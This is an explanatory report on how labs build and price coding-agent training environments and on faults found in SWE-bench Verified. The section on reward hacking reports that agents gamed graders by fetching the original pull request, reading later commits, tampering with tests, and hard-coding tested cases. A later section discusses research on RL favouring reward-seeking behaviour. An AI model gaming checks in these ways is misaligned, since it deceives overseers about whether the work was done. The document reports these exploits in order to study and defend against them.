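The ratings in step 4 are much weaker than human review. Badertdinov and colleagues trained the second model on OpenAI reviewers' judgements for SWE-bench Verified, then tested it on 413 examples not used in training. It rated the clarity of issues correctly 79% of the time, but 80% of those examples had the same label, so always choosing that label would have been just as accurate. It rated the fairness of tests correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label.

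### From 11% to 39%

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used SWE-rebench to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. They first cut the 21,336 tasks to 7,249, removing those with unclear issues or faulty tests, those where the model would have to guess a function's name, and those whose fixes changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines. They also ran the tests 50 times and dropped tasks whose results varied.

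The untrained model attempted each remaining task ten times and succeeded 6,548 times, or in about 9% of attempts. The researchers fine-tuned it on those successes, excluding steps with badly formatted commands because formatting had been its main weakness.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a method based on GRPO and groups of ten attempts at each task. A penalty for taking too many steps grew as an attempt approached the step limit, where it cancelled out the reward for passing. In a second stage, they doubled the number of steps the model could take and the amount of text it could read. They also removed tasks that the model had never solved or now solved more than two thirds of the time.

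| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks from May | New tasks from June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The new tasks came from SWE-rebench's monthly collections, which the researchers had kept out of training. Scores on them more than doubled, rising by 20.5 points for May and 17.1 for June, compared with a rise of 27.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the improvement. But the second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing measurable on the new tasks, so it is unclear how much that stage helped.

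The original model solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified when given ten attempts, and after training it solved more than that in one. So training probably did more than help the model consistently solve problems it could already solve occasionally, though formatting errors may have hidden some of the original's ability.

The starting model was old and weak by 2025 standards, and 39% was about half the best score at the time. Still, the experiment showed that training on a public, automatically built set of tasks could more than triple a model's score without a stronger model to imitate.

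### Microsoft's pipeline

Microsoft AI applied a similar method on a much larger scale for MAI-Thinking-1, and published how many pull requests survived each stage:

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests on GitHub | 102 million | |
| Merged, with tests and a linked issue | 4.87 million | 4.8% |
| Environment builds | 2.08 million | 43% |
| Tests can tell the fix from the original code | 745,452 | 36% |
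| Task works in the training system | 265,617 | 36% |

About one in 384 pull requests became a task. The tasks come from 94,044 repositories, with an average of nearly three per repository, compared with 191 in SWE-bench. A model trained on them gets a lot of practice working with unfamiliar code and little in any one project.

The first filter removed pull requests that had no tests, had no linked issue, or changed 15 or more files. An agent then read each repository, wrote instructions for building a container image, and ran the tests to see whether the installation worked.

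Microsoft then looked for fail-to-pass tests the same way the SWE-bench researchers had, and most of the environments that had built successfully didn't have any.

At this point, 15.3% of the 4.87 million candidates were left, close to SWE-rebench's 14%. Microsoft then moved the tasks to the system it uses for training and checked them again. Each task had to fail every time with no change submitted and pass every time with the human fix. Almost two thirds didn't meet this standard. Some gave different results on different runs, and others broke because the training system had stricter limits on network access, memory or time. The size of a published set may therefore overstate how many of its tasks will work on another lab's machines.

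Each minute, the pipeline produced about 20 environments that passed the grading check, using 10,000 processor cores and a limit of 12 million model tokens a minute. That is up to 600,000 tokens per successful environment, including those used on failures. At that rate, 745,452 environments would take about 26 days. Microsoft found that model tokens, rather than processors or disks, limited the speed.

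### Vague prompts and rejected environments

A task can pass all these checks and still be unfair. Microsoft often found prompts like "fix things", where only the hidden tests showed what the project's programmers had wanted. So it put an agent into each environment to read the prompt, the code and the tests. The agent scored the task on how clear the prompt was, how good the tests were, whether anything gave away the answer and whether the task was feasible. If the score was low, the agent rewrote the prompt. The 265,617 tasks are those that reached this stage.

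In the scikit-learn task from SWE-bench, the test accepted only one exact wording of a warning. A fair rewrite of the prompt would quote that wording but not name the file and line to change, because finding them is part of the task.

Rewriting the prompts makes the reward more reliable but the prompts less realistic. Real users write vague requests, and a model trained only on complete ones gets no practice at working out what someone means or asking them to clarify.

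Microsoft also recycled some of the about 1.8 million environments that had built successfully but failed a later check, often because the prompt was poor or the tests covered too little. Many still ran, so Microsoft had models write new problems and tests for them, using methods inspired by SWE-smith and similar projects. Reusing these environments avoided repeating the installation, which is a large part of the work.

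MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the whole training recipe contributed to that score, so it doesn't show how much the environments added. Changes in the model's behaviour are more informative. Early in training, it tended to list its changes and declare the task finished after a few basic checks. Later, before submitting, it regularly went back over the requirements and ran unit tests, which a model can only learn to do in an environment where it can run the code.

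### What GLM-5 and KAT-Coder added

*GLM-5* describes a wider range of tasks, including bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), in repository environments that cover nine programming languages.

The GLM-5 Team also used models to create thousands of terminal tasks. For some, a model generated ideas from real examples, one agent turned the ideas into working tasks, and another looked for mistakes and exploitable shortcuts. For others, an agent read a web page about programming, wrote a task based on it, and revised the task until it passed automatic checks.

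In the first group, more than 90% of the containers built correctly, compared with 43% for Microsoft's pull requests. This is unsurprising, because an agent that invents a task can choose software it can install. But models write the task, the tests and the solution's requirements, so the same mistake could appear in all three and pass every check. For example, some of the K2 Team's early graders reported success without checking anything.

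Kuaishou's team built more than 100,000 environments from real pull requests and commits, in 12 languages. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, one agent writes an installation script and another runs it. The second agent accepts the environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests run and the results are the same each time, which guards against silently skipped tests. The share of installations that succeeded rose from 16.5% to 57.2% after the team gave the first agent templates for common languages and a library of recipes that had worked before. A lab that has already built many environments can therefore build new ones more easily than a newcomer.

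The team wrote new prompts for its tasks instead of relying on the original issues. It based each problem description mainly on the human fix and each list of requirements mainly on the tests.

It also found a use for tasks that its model never solved, which a lab would otherwise discard because they provide no training signal in an ordinary group of attempts. The team gave the model hints about what to inspect, without revealing the solution, and the pass rate on these tasks rose from zero to about 20%. The model then wrote a new trajectory that reached the same fix without mentioning the hint, and the team trained on it. Because the model already had the fix when it wrote the new trajectory, some of the reasoning may make the solution look easier to find than it was.

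Training runs for the previous version kept collapsing or improving very slowly, and the team spent a long time adjusting the learning algorithm. It then checked a sample of attempts and found that its own sandbox had caused at least one failure in about 16% of them. In one case, a faulty setting had reversed the grader's verdict on 6% to 7% of attempts.

Errors like that do the most harm on hard tasks. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and the grader reverses 6% of its verdicts at random, about 4.7% of attempts are correct and marked as passes, while 5.7% are wrong but marked as passes. More than half of the apparent successes are therefore failures, which training still reinforces. The team cut sandbox errors to below 2%, and collapses became about ten times rarer.

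The GLM-5 Team excluded attempts affected by crashes. If more than half of a group's attempts remained valid, it repeated some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise it discarded the whole group.

### Reward hacking in repositories

Public repositories have a weakness as training material because the answers are public too. Microsoft AI used a language model to monitor attempts during training, had people review the ones it flagged, and found three main ways agents got the reward without doing the work.

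Some agents searched the internet for the original pull request. Microsoft responded by cutting off network access or allowing only the connections a task needed.

Other models found the fix in the project's recorded history, which often contained changes made after the bug report. Microsoft deleted only the history after the starting point, because programmers have good reasons to look at a project's past. Kuaishou's team removed the whole history, which leaves less room for mistakes but gives the model no practice with a tool that programmers use every day.

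The third way was to tamper with the tests. Microsoft's grader restores any test files the agent changed and adds the hidden tests only after the agent finishes. An agent can still interfere with the software that runs the tests, so Microsoft continued to monitor attempts and add safeguards.

None of these measures catches a change that passes the real tests for a bad reason, such as code that handles only the tested cases. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* argues that requiring every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test to succeed prevents reward hacking. This claim seems too strong, since the same report describes attempts that passed by hard-coding behaviour and using other shortcuts.

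The team also scores whether the agent explored the code, followed the project's conventions and checked its own fix. It removes or gives less weight to successful attempts that relied on shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, some of these judgements come from a second model that the team trained on human labels. The agent could learn to satisfy that model instead of doing good work, which is why DeepSeek avoided model graders for R1's coding tasks.

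### Does varied training favour reward seeking?

Labs can block the tricks they know about, but reinforcement learning strengthens anything that tends to accompany a high score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, it is

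$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an attempt has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is the factor by which training makes that attempt more or less likely. The bars mark averages. If attempts with the trait tend to get a higher $w$, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common.

Suppose 20% of attempts search the project's history. Those attempts pass 80% of the time, and the others pass 40% of the time. Each update makes passing attempts 10% more likely relative to failing ones. One update raises the share of attempts that search the history from 20% to only 20.6%. If the pass rates stay the same, the share reaches about 92% after 100 updates.

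A trait that doesn't cause success, such as writing long comments, can spread in the same way if it appears alongside good solutions. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Their estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 3 December 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will accept and aims for that.

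Training on more projects can favor general strategies over project-specific tricks. In a simplified case where 10,000 updates are divided evenly among 10 projects, a trick that works in only one project can be reinforced by at most 1,000 updates. With 10,000 projects, it can be reinforced by only one. A strategy that works in every project can benefit from all 10,000 updates in both cases. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly suggests that reward-seeking reasoning can dominate after sufficiently varied training, even if it is very rare at the start.

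The prediction matters for repository training because labs have been rapidly adding variety. SWE-bench used 12 repositories, while Microsoft used 94,044. Kuaishou's team also varied the harness, including tool names and output formats, so that its model couldn't rely on any one setup.

Careful programming also works everywhere, so varied training should strengthen it too. Which strategy training strengthens more probably depends on the graders. A model has little to gain from studying a grader that accepts only good solutions, but if many graders share a weakness, looking for it helps the model across thousands of projects.

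Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several reinforcement learning setups, which supports using it to measure how traits spread. Evidence that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and versions from later in training followed the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The two models were trained differently, so the original result may still hold for o3.

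Both studies compared models with more and less reinforcement learning, so neither tested the prediction about variety. To test it on coding, a lab could train two copies of a model using the same amount of computation, one on a few hundred repositories and the other on 100,000. It could then give both copies tasks where the grader would accept something the user clearly didn't want. Ordinary benchmark scores can't test the prediction, because a model that has learned to do the task can pass the same tests as one that has learned to satisfy the grader.

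## What labs pay for coding tasks, 2025 to 2026

Labs that build their own tasks from public code also buy tasks from other companies. Much of what outsiders know about prices comes from interviews by Barber and Denain, which Epoch AI had published by early February 2026. They spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more.

Several interviewees agreed that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Interviewees rarely mentioned prices of $20,000, which were for especially complex software engineering tasks. One founder said contracts are often worth seven figures a quarter or more, while a researcher at a newer lab had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At the usual prices, $500,000 buys between 250 and 2,500 tasks. Microsoft AI built about 265,000 tasks from public pull requests for MAI-Thinking-1, so a lab that pays these prices presumably expects something an automated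 pipeline can't provide.

Two founders independently said that an exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same tasks to other labs. The premium makes sense if the supplier could otherwise sell a good task to four or five buyers. It also makes quoted prices hard to compare, since a $2,000 exclusive task and a $500 shared one may have taken the same amount of work to make.

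Labour probably makes up much of the price of a handmade task. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk from mid-2026, Brendan Foody, the chief executive of the supplier Mercor, gave the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report on a Mercor financial document. At that margin, the task would sell for about $2,240, and a $200 task would pay for less than an hour of the same expert's time. Many experts cost less than $150 an hour. ForkLog's *Office AI* reports that only about 20% of the contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earned more than $90 an hour.

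### From test-passing fixes to simulated workplaces

One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving away from simple fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass fixes like those in SWE-bench Verified. The newer ones resemble a programmer's workplace: "They have GitHub, they have Linear, they have a code IDE." Linear is an issue tracker, and an IDE is a code editor with built-in tools for running and debugging programs.

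*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how suppliers can build a simulated workplace by connecting a copy of the messaging program Slack to a browser and a code editor. Halfway through the task, the model might get a Slack message asking for a change to the feature it is building. In SWE-bench, by contrast, the model gets the whole request at the start, and the request doesn't change during the task.

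This kind of task is harder to grade. A researcher at a newer lab pointed out that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. METR found a similar gap between passing tests and good engineering when maintainers reviewed AI-written pull requests.

A coding environment usually holds only one task, because setting up another repository is relatively cheap. A copy of an office program is expensive but can support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack, compared with about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website. The $300,000 copy would add $1,000 to the cost of each task if a lab used it for 300 tasks, and $100 if the lab used it for 3,000. A supplier that has built such a copy therefore has a strong reason to write many tasks for it.

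It is unclear how far the market has moved in this direction. The founder described a trend, and neither the interviews nor the SemiAnalysis article gives the share of coding sales that involve a simulated workplace.

### The suppliers

Surge, Mercor and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments as well. One founder explained their advantage to Barber and Denain by saying "they have the guys". A lab that suddenly needs thousands of tasks can get them sooner from a company that already manages thousands of contractors than by hiring people itself.

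Turing seems to have added environments while keeping its contest problems. Its catalogue also includes coding prompts with human-checked reasoning, much like the written explanations that OpenAI's contractors seem to have produced in 2022 and 2023. ForkLog reports that Turing has more than 1,000 environments, including copies of Airbnb and Excel, but most of ForkLog's examples are for office work.

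Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge's yearly revenue is close to $1 billion, and they believe the company sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai as well as to American labs.

Mercor began as a hiring tool and still sometimes supplies experts by the hour. By mid-2026, it mostly sold custom tasks, priced per task, along with ready-made datasets that several customers could buy. That July, it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor's chief executive had already invested in Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), so the deal is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase between unconnected companies would be. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes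 the next stage as selling the same services to ordinary companies that want to train their own models.

Kourabi and Patel describe Mechanize, a startup with no earlier labelling business, as focused on software engineering tasks. They list it among more than 35 companies that had emerged to sell environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

Coding environments were most in demand, according to Kourabi and Patel, but the big labs bought them in different ways. Anthropic worked with more than a dozen environment companies and was often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think it wanted many suppliers so that competition would push prices down. OpenAI bought from fewer companies but spent more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, separate research teams made their own purchases and were particularly interested in coding and machine learning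 tasks. Much of this is what SemiAnalysis believes about private deals, so the general pattern is more reliable than the details.

Labs also compete with their suppliers. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI was building its own team to produce human data. With an in-house team, a lab avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. Secrecy became more pressing in 2026, when Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach. As labs do more of the work themselves, suppliers' sales become a less complete measure of labs' demand.

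### The $1 billion report

The most widely repeated figure about this market, that Anthropic would spend $1 billion on environments, comes from The Information. According to Barber and Denain, the publication reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. ForkLog puts the figure at "up to $1 billion" and calls the plan a rumour. It adds that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on environments and human experts in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. All these figures are for planned spending, and they cover office software, science and other areas as well as code.

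Later figures don't settle whether Anthropic spent the money. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by a venture capital firm, calls Anthropic the largest single buyer of coding and computer-use environments, but estimates that it spends only tens of millions of dollars a year across the suppliers of those environments. If that is right, Anthropic's annual spending with those suppliers was less than a tenth of the reported sum when Wing made the estimate.

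Mercor's accounts suggest a much larger market by 2026. It took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) from companies that develop AI models. Sales on that scale make it believable that a single leading lab spends $1 billion a year on outside data of all kinds. But Mercor also sells evaluations and tasks in law, medicine and finance, and its reported revenue doesn't separate environments from other products or coding from other fields.

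Even $1 billion would be small next to the cost of computation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that total for the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 6% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for a full year.

### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

If computation costs this much more than tasks, saving money on tasks may be a mistake. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made this argument for Mechanize in August 2025:

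1. Every attempt uses computation that the lab could have sold to customers. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its model Grok 4, so they used that as the cost.
2. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task takes about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, frontier training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed fivefold growth a year, which would bring the length to 500,000 within a year.
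3. At that length, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480.
4. A lab uses the same task in several research and production runs. With five uses, the total is $2,400.

A lab that pays only $100 for a task would then spend $2,400 on training with it, and most of that would be wasted if the task teaches the model little. Erdil and colleagues concluded that labs should increase spending on tasks and computation together, and predicted prices of a few thousand dollars per task.

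The group size matters a lot, and the essay seems to have it wrong. Erdil and colleagues attribute 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper on that model gives 16. Other labs have used both smaller and larger groups. At $7.50 per attempt, the totals are:

| Attempts in a group | Example | One use | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | LEGO-RL | $60 | $300 |
| 16 | DeepSeek-R1 | $120 | $600 |
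| 64 | Mechanize's assumption | $480 | $2,400 |
| 128 | MAI-Thinking-1 | $960 | $4,800 |

The calculation could overstate the cost of an attempt, because a market price includes the seller's profit and a lab couldn't necessarily find customers for all the computation it uses in training. It could also understate the cost, because it leaves out updating the model and processing the long conversation that an agent rereads at every step. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research made a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) of $10 to $1,000 for training on one hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each.

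The $7.50 figure looks reasonable for an expensive model, given prices a year later. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports that four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost customers between $1.26 and $8.19 per task on its tests of office work. The models were set to reason as much as possible, and the tasks weren't coding. Paper Instruments' own model, built on a small open one, cost 13 cents per task, so a lab training a model of that size stands to waste much less computation per task.

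Five uses may be too many or too few. A lab might reuse a task with each new model it trains, but only until its models always solve the task.

Even if the $2,400 figure is right, it doesn't necessarily justify paying thousands for a task. With $2,400 of computation, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so the $2,000 task is the better buy only if the model learns at least 1.76 times as much from it. With 16 attempts per group, computation costs $600, and the model has to learn 3.7 times as much. Erdil and colleagues don't measure how much more a model learns from a costlier task. Their case is stronger for a lab that has plenty of money but can't get more chips, because it wants the most learning from each hour of computation and cares less about the price of tasks.

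A lab can also find many bad tasks before spending $2,400 on each. Microsoft AI's screening round of 16 attempts per problem would cost $120 at Mechanize's rate. It catches tasks of the wrong difficulty, but not tasks whose tests accept wrong code, because their pass rates may look normal. Careful human work is probably most valuable on those tests, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said making a grader resistant to reward hacking takes many rounds of revision.

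Huxiu reports that model developers who buy data now run ablations, comparing training with and without a dataset to see whether it helped.

Mechanize sells the kind of carefully built task that the essay recommends, and the essay ends with a hiring notice. Because of that commercial interest, the essay's assumptions, which all support a high price, deserve close scrutiny even if the arithmetic is right. Barber and Denain include the $2,400 estimate alongside the prices from their interviews, but they are only quoting it, so it isn't independent support.

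### The forecast a year later

Erdil and colleagues expected that within about a year, labs would favour quality over quantity, pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models, and rely less and less on automatically generated tasks and cheap contract work.

Prices moved some way towards the forecast. In the interviews from early 2026, most tasks still cost no more than $2,000. By mid-2026, Foody was using $2,000 as an example of what a customer might pay for a legal task, and gave Mercor's range as $50 to $10,000. Some of Mercor's tasks take a person up to a month. Foody's figures aren't specific to coding, and Mercor, as a seller, has an interest in making high prices sound normal.

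Labs still want large numbers of tasks, however. Foody said in the Sequoia Capital talk that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such order would cost $100 million a month, almost as much as Mercor's revenue from all its customers, which averaged about $102 million a month in the first half of 2026. Either orders of this size were new or unusual, or most of the tasks cost far less than $2,000.

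The forecast was least accurate about automatic production, at least for code. Microsoft's pipeline for turning pull requests into tasks used up to 600,000 model tokens for each environment that passed the grading check. Even at $15 per million tokens, that is at most $9 per environment, or about $25 for each task that survived the final checks, excluding machines and salaries. That $25 is an eighth of the lowest price interviewees usually saw for a bought task.

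Cheap tasks can also be useful for training. *CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) describes agents that turned working features of open-source programs into 5,545 training tasks, wrote the tests and filtered the results. Training on these tasks improved the model MiMo-V2.5 on all five benchmarks tested, including ones for repairing bugs and building whole programs, and the gains grew with the number of good tasks. *CodeMidas* does not compare its tasks with handmade ones costing thousands of dollars, so a model might still learn more per attempt from the handmade tasks.

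Foody, whose company depends on selling human work, made a similar concession. He said that people generally have to write tasks because a model can't reliably judge work beyond its own ability, but he named code as a rare exception. Judging by the 2026 evidence, labs most likely buy expensive tasks for work that automatic methods handle badly, and mass-produce the rest.

### Low-paid data work

A month before the cost argument, Mechanize published a broader one, *Sweatshop data is over*. In it, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued that workers earning a few dollars an hour could supply the data early chatbots needed, but that models had now mastered the basics. To teach a model to manage a large software project, they wrote, labs would need interactive environments instead of fixed datasets, and full-time specialists to work on those environments for months. They blamed the weaknesses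 of existing coding tools on training that mainly rewarded code for passing simple tests.

In the TIME article *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) replied that the big money had indeed moved to expert data, but low-paid work continued. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Perrigo that the number of these workers was not falling: "Quite the opposite." Workers who used to label data or moderate content, often in Kenya, the Philippines and India, were now checking whether existing AI models worked as intended.

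This answers the essay's title well but mostly doesn't address the claim about coding, because Perrigo's examples are content moderation and checking models. In a closer example, Kourabi and Patel report that environment companies hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, then sell the copies for about $20,000 each. So some of the work behind expensive environments still goes to places where programmers are cheaper, though Kourabi and Patel don't say what these developers are paid.

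The prediction about full-time staff also looks wrong at Mercor, which pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its experts may earn far more than the labellers did, but the company still hires them by the project.

### Would better tasks cause a sudden jump?

Redwood Research thought it unlikely that a lab could improve its models very quickly by buying good training environments, even if most environments were poor in 2025. It argued that earlier improvements in environments had already helped produce the existing trend, so labs would need further improvements just to keep progress going at the same rate. It still expected better environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the following year or two.

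A supporter of the sudden-jump view could reply that labs had only recently begun to take environments seriously. Redwood answered that the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as useful, so the net gain would be modest. That is plausible as a general rule, but it holds only if labs had already divided their effort fairly well. Redwood admitted that its argument would be wrong if environments were a much better use of money than everything else, and said only that public evidence didn't support this.

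Redwood largely agreed with Mechanize about spending. It thought a lab could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the compute to train with it, within a factor of ten or so. It calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000, and said it was unclear how much labs would gain from higher quality.

Redwood also assumed that AI would take over building environments gradually. It expected models to help people make mediocre environments well before they could make good ones mostly alone, which it guessed might take about three years. CodeMidas appeared about a year later, with agents doing every stage from describing a feature to testing the finished task. For coding, that ability seems to have arrived sooner than Redwood expected, which weakens this part of its case for steady progress.

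## Harder repository tests and their faults, 2025 to 2026

A lab that spends heavily on training tasks needs separate tests to see whether the training helped. For repository work, labs mostly used SWE-bench Verified until early 2026. By then the best score was 80.9% and rising slowly, and it was unclear whether the hundred or so unsolved tasks were too hard for the models or impossible for anyone.

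### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark on 23 February 2026. It covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or programmer.

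In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they accepted only one way of writing the fix. One example comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. It includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, the notes in Python code that give the kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name:

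```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions a function called `get_annotation`, but the test file crashes if a model solves the problem without one. The task passed both the SWE-bench researchers' filter and OpenAI's 2024 review.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the prompt didn't mention. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` that finds values of $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. A user reported that it missed the answer 0 when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. The prompt contains only this report, but the pull request that fixed the bug also resolved two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix correctly but still failed the tests.

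The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then have solved about 97% of the fair tasks, leaving almost no room to measure further progress. The number of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Any faults there are more likely to be tests that accept wrong fixes.

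The audit also affects METR's study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written changes. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests, and called the assumption fairly reasonable. If some of those changes were correct, the study somewhat understates how often the models did acceptable work.

### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

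Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, and the record score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. Memorization could therefore account for a gain that large, although the audit doesn't show that it did.

OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely, using GPT-5 to question other models:

1. GPT-5 received a task's ID, description, tests and human fix.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different ways of getting another model to reveal what it knew about the task.
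3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the other model had revealed beyond what GPT-5 had told it. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

The three models questioned, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each reproduced details of the fix or the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that an Astropy programmer had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a Django task, supplied the corrected pattern for valid usernames, with line numbers, though it slightly misquoted the issue's title.

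Given a Django task's ID and part of its title, GPT-5.2 produced the condition that the programmer had added, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but its published answer places the condition a few lines too early, before Django looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. That version would refuse some valid logins. Even such imperfect memorization can be enough to supply a name that the hidden tests require.

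OpenAI didn't say how many tasks each model recalled, so the experiment shows that contamination existed but not how much it raised scores. Removing the benchmark from the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the fixes are now part of Django's and Astropy's own code.

Ofir Press, who co-created SWE-bench, rejects the broader argument that benchmarks built from public code are invalid because models have trained on the answers. He pointed out in a June post that scores on such benchmarks start near zero, which would be odd if models had memorised the answers (Press, 2026). This is a good argument about 2023, when Claude 2 solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks even though the fixes were already public. It is weaker for models from late 2025, which could recall some of the fixes.

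OpenAI also had a competitive reason to drop SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history, according to METR, and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that contamination can make rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can read the faulty tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

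### How Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can see the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Private, for checking later whether models have overfitted to the public part |
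| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need only one or two changed lines. Deng and colleagues excluded small edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. They also limited each project to 100 tasks so that none could dominate as Django does in SWE-bench Verified.

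The benchmark uses open-source projects with licences such as the GPL to discourage labs from training on the code. These licences let anyone use the code, but anyone who distributes software built from it must release that software on the same terms. Labs can still download the code, so the licence protects the benchmark only if they choose not to train on it. The startups' code is better protected because Scale AI bought it privately.

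The team built the tasks like this:

1. Engineers installed each project in a container by hand.
2. The team took pairs of consecutive versions from a project's history in which the later version fixed a bug or added a feature. It split each change into tests and a reference solution, as in SWE-bench.
3. It ran the tests several times with the reference solution and dropped tasks with unstable results. People then removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.
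4. People rewrote the description and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests called particular functions or classes, they listed those names too.

The last step was meant to prevent faults like the one in the Pylint task. One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The model has to make the site look up a book's details on Google Books when Amazon has none. The requirements give the name of the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and the web address it must use. They also require the program to log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

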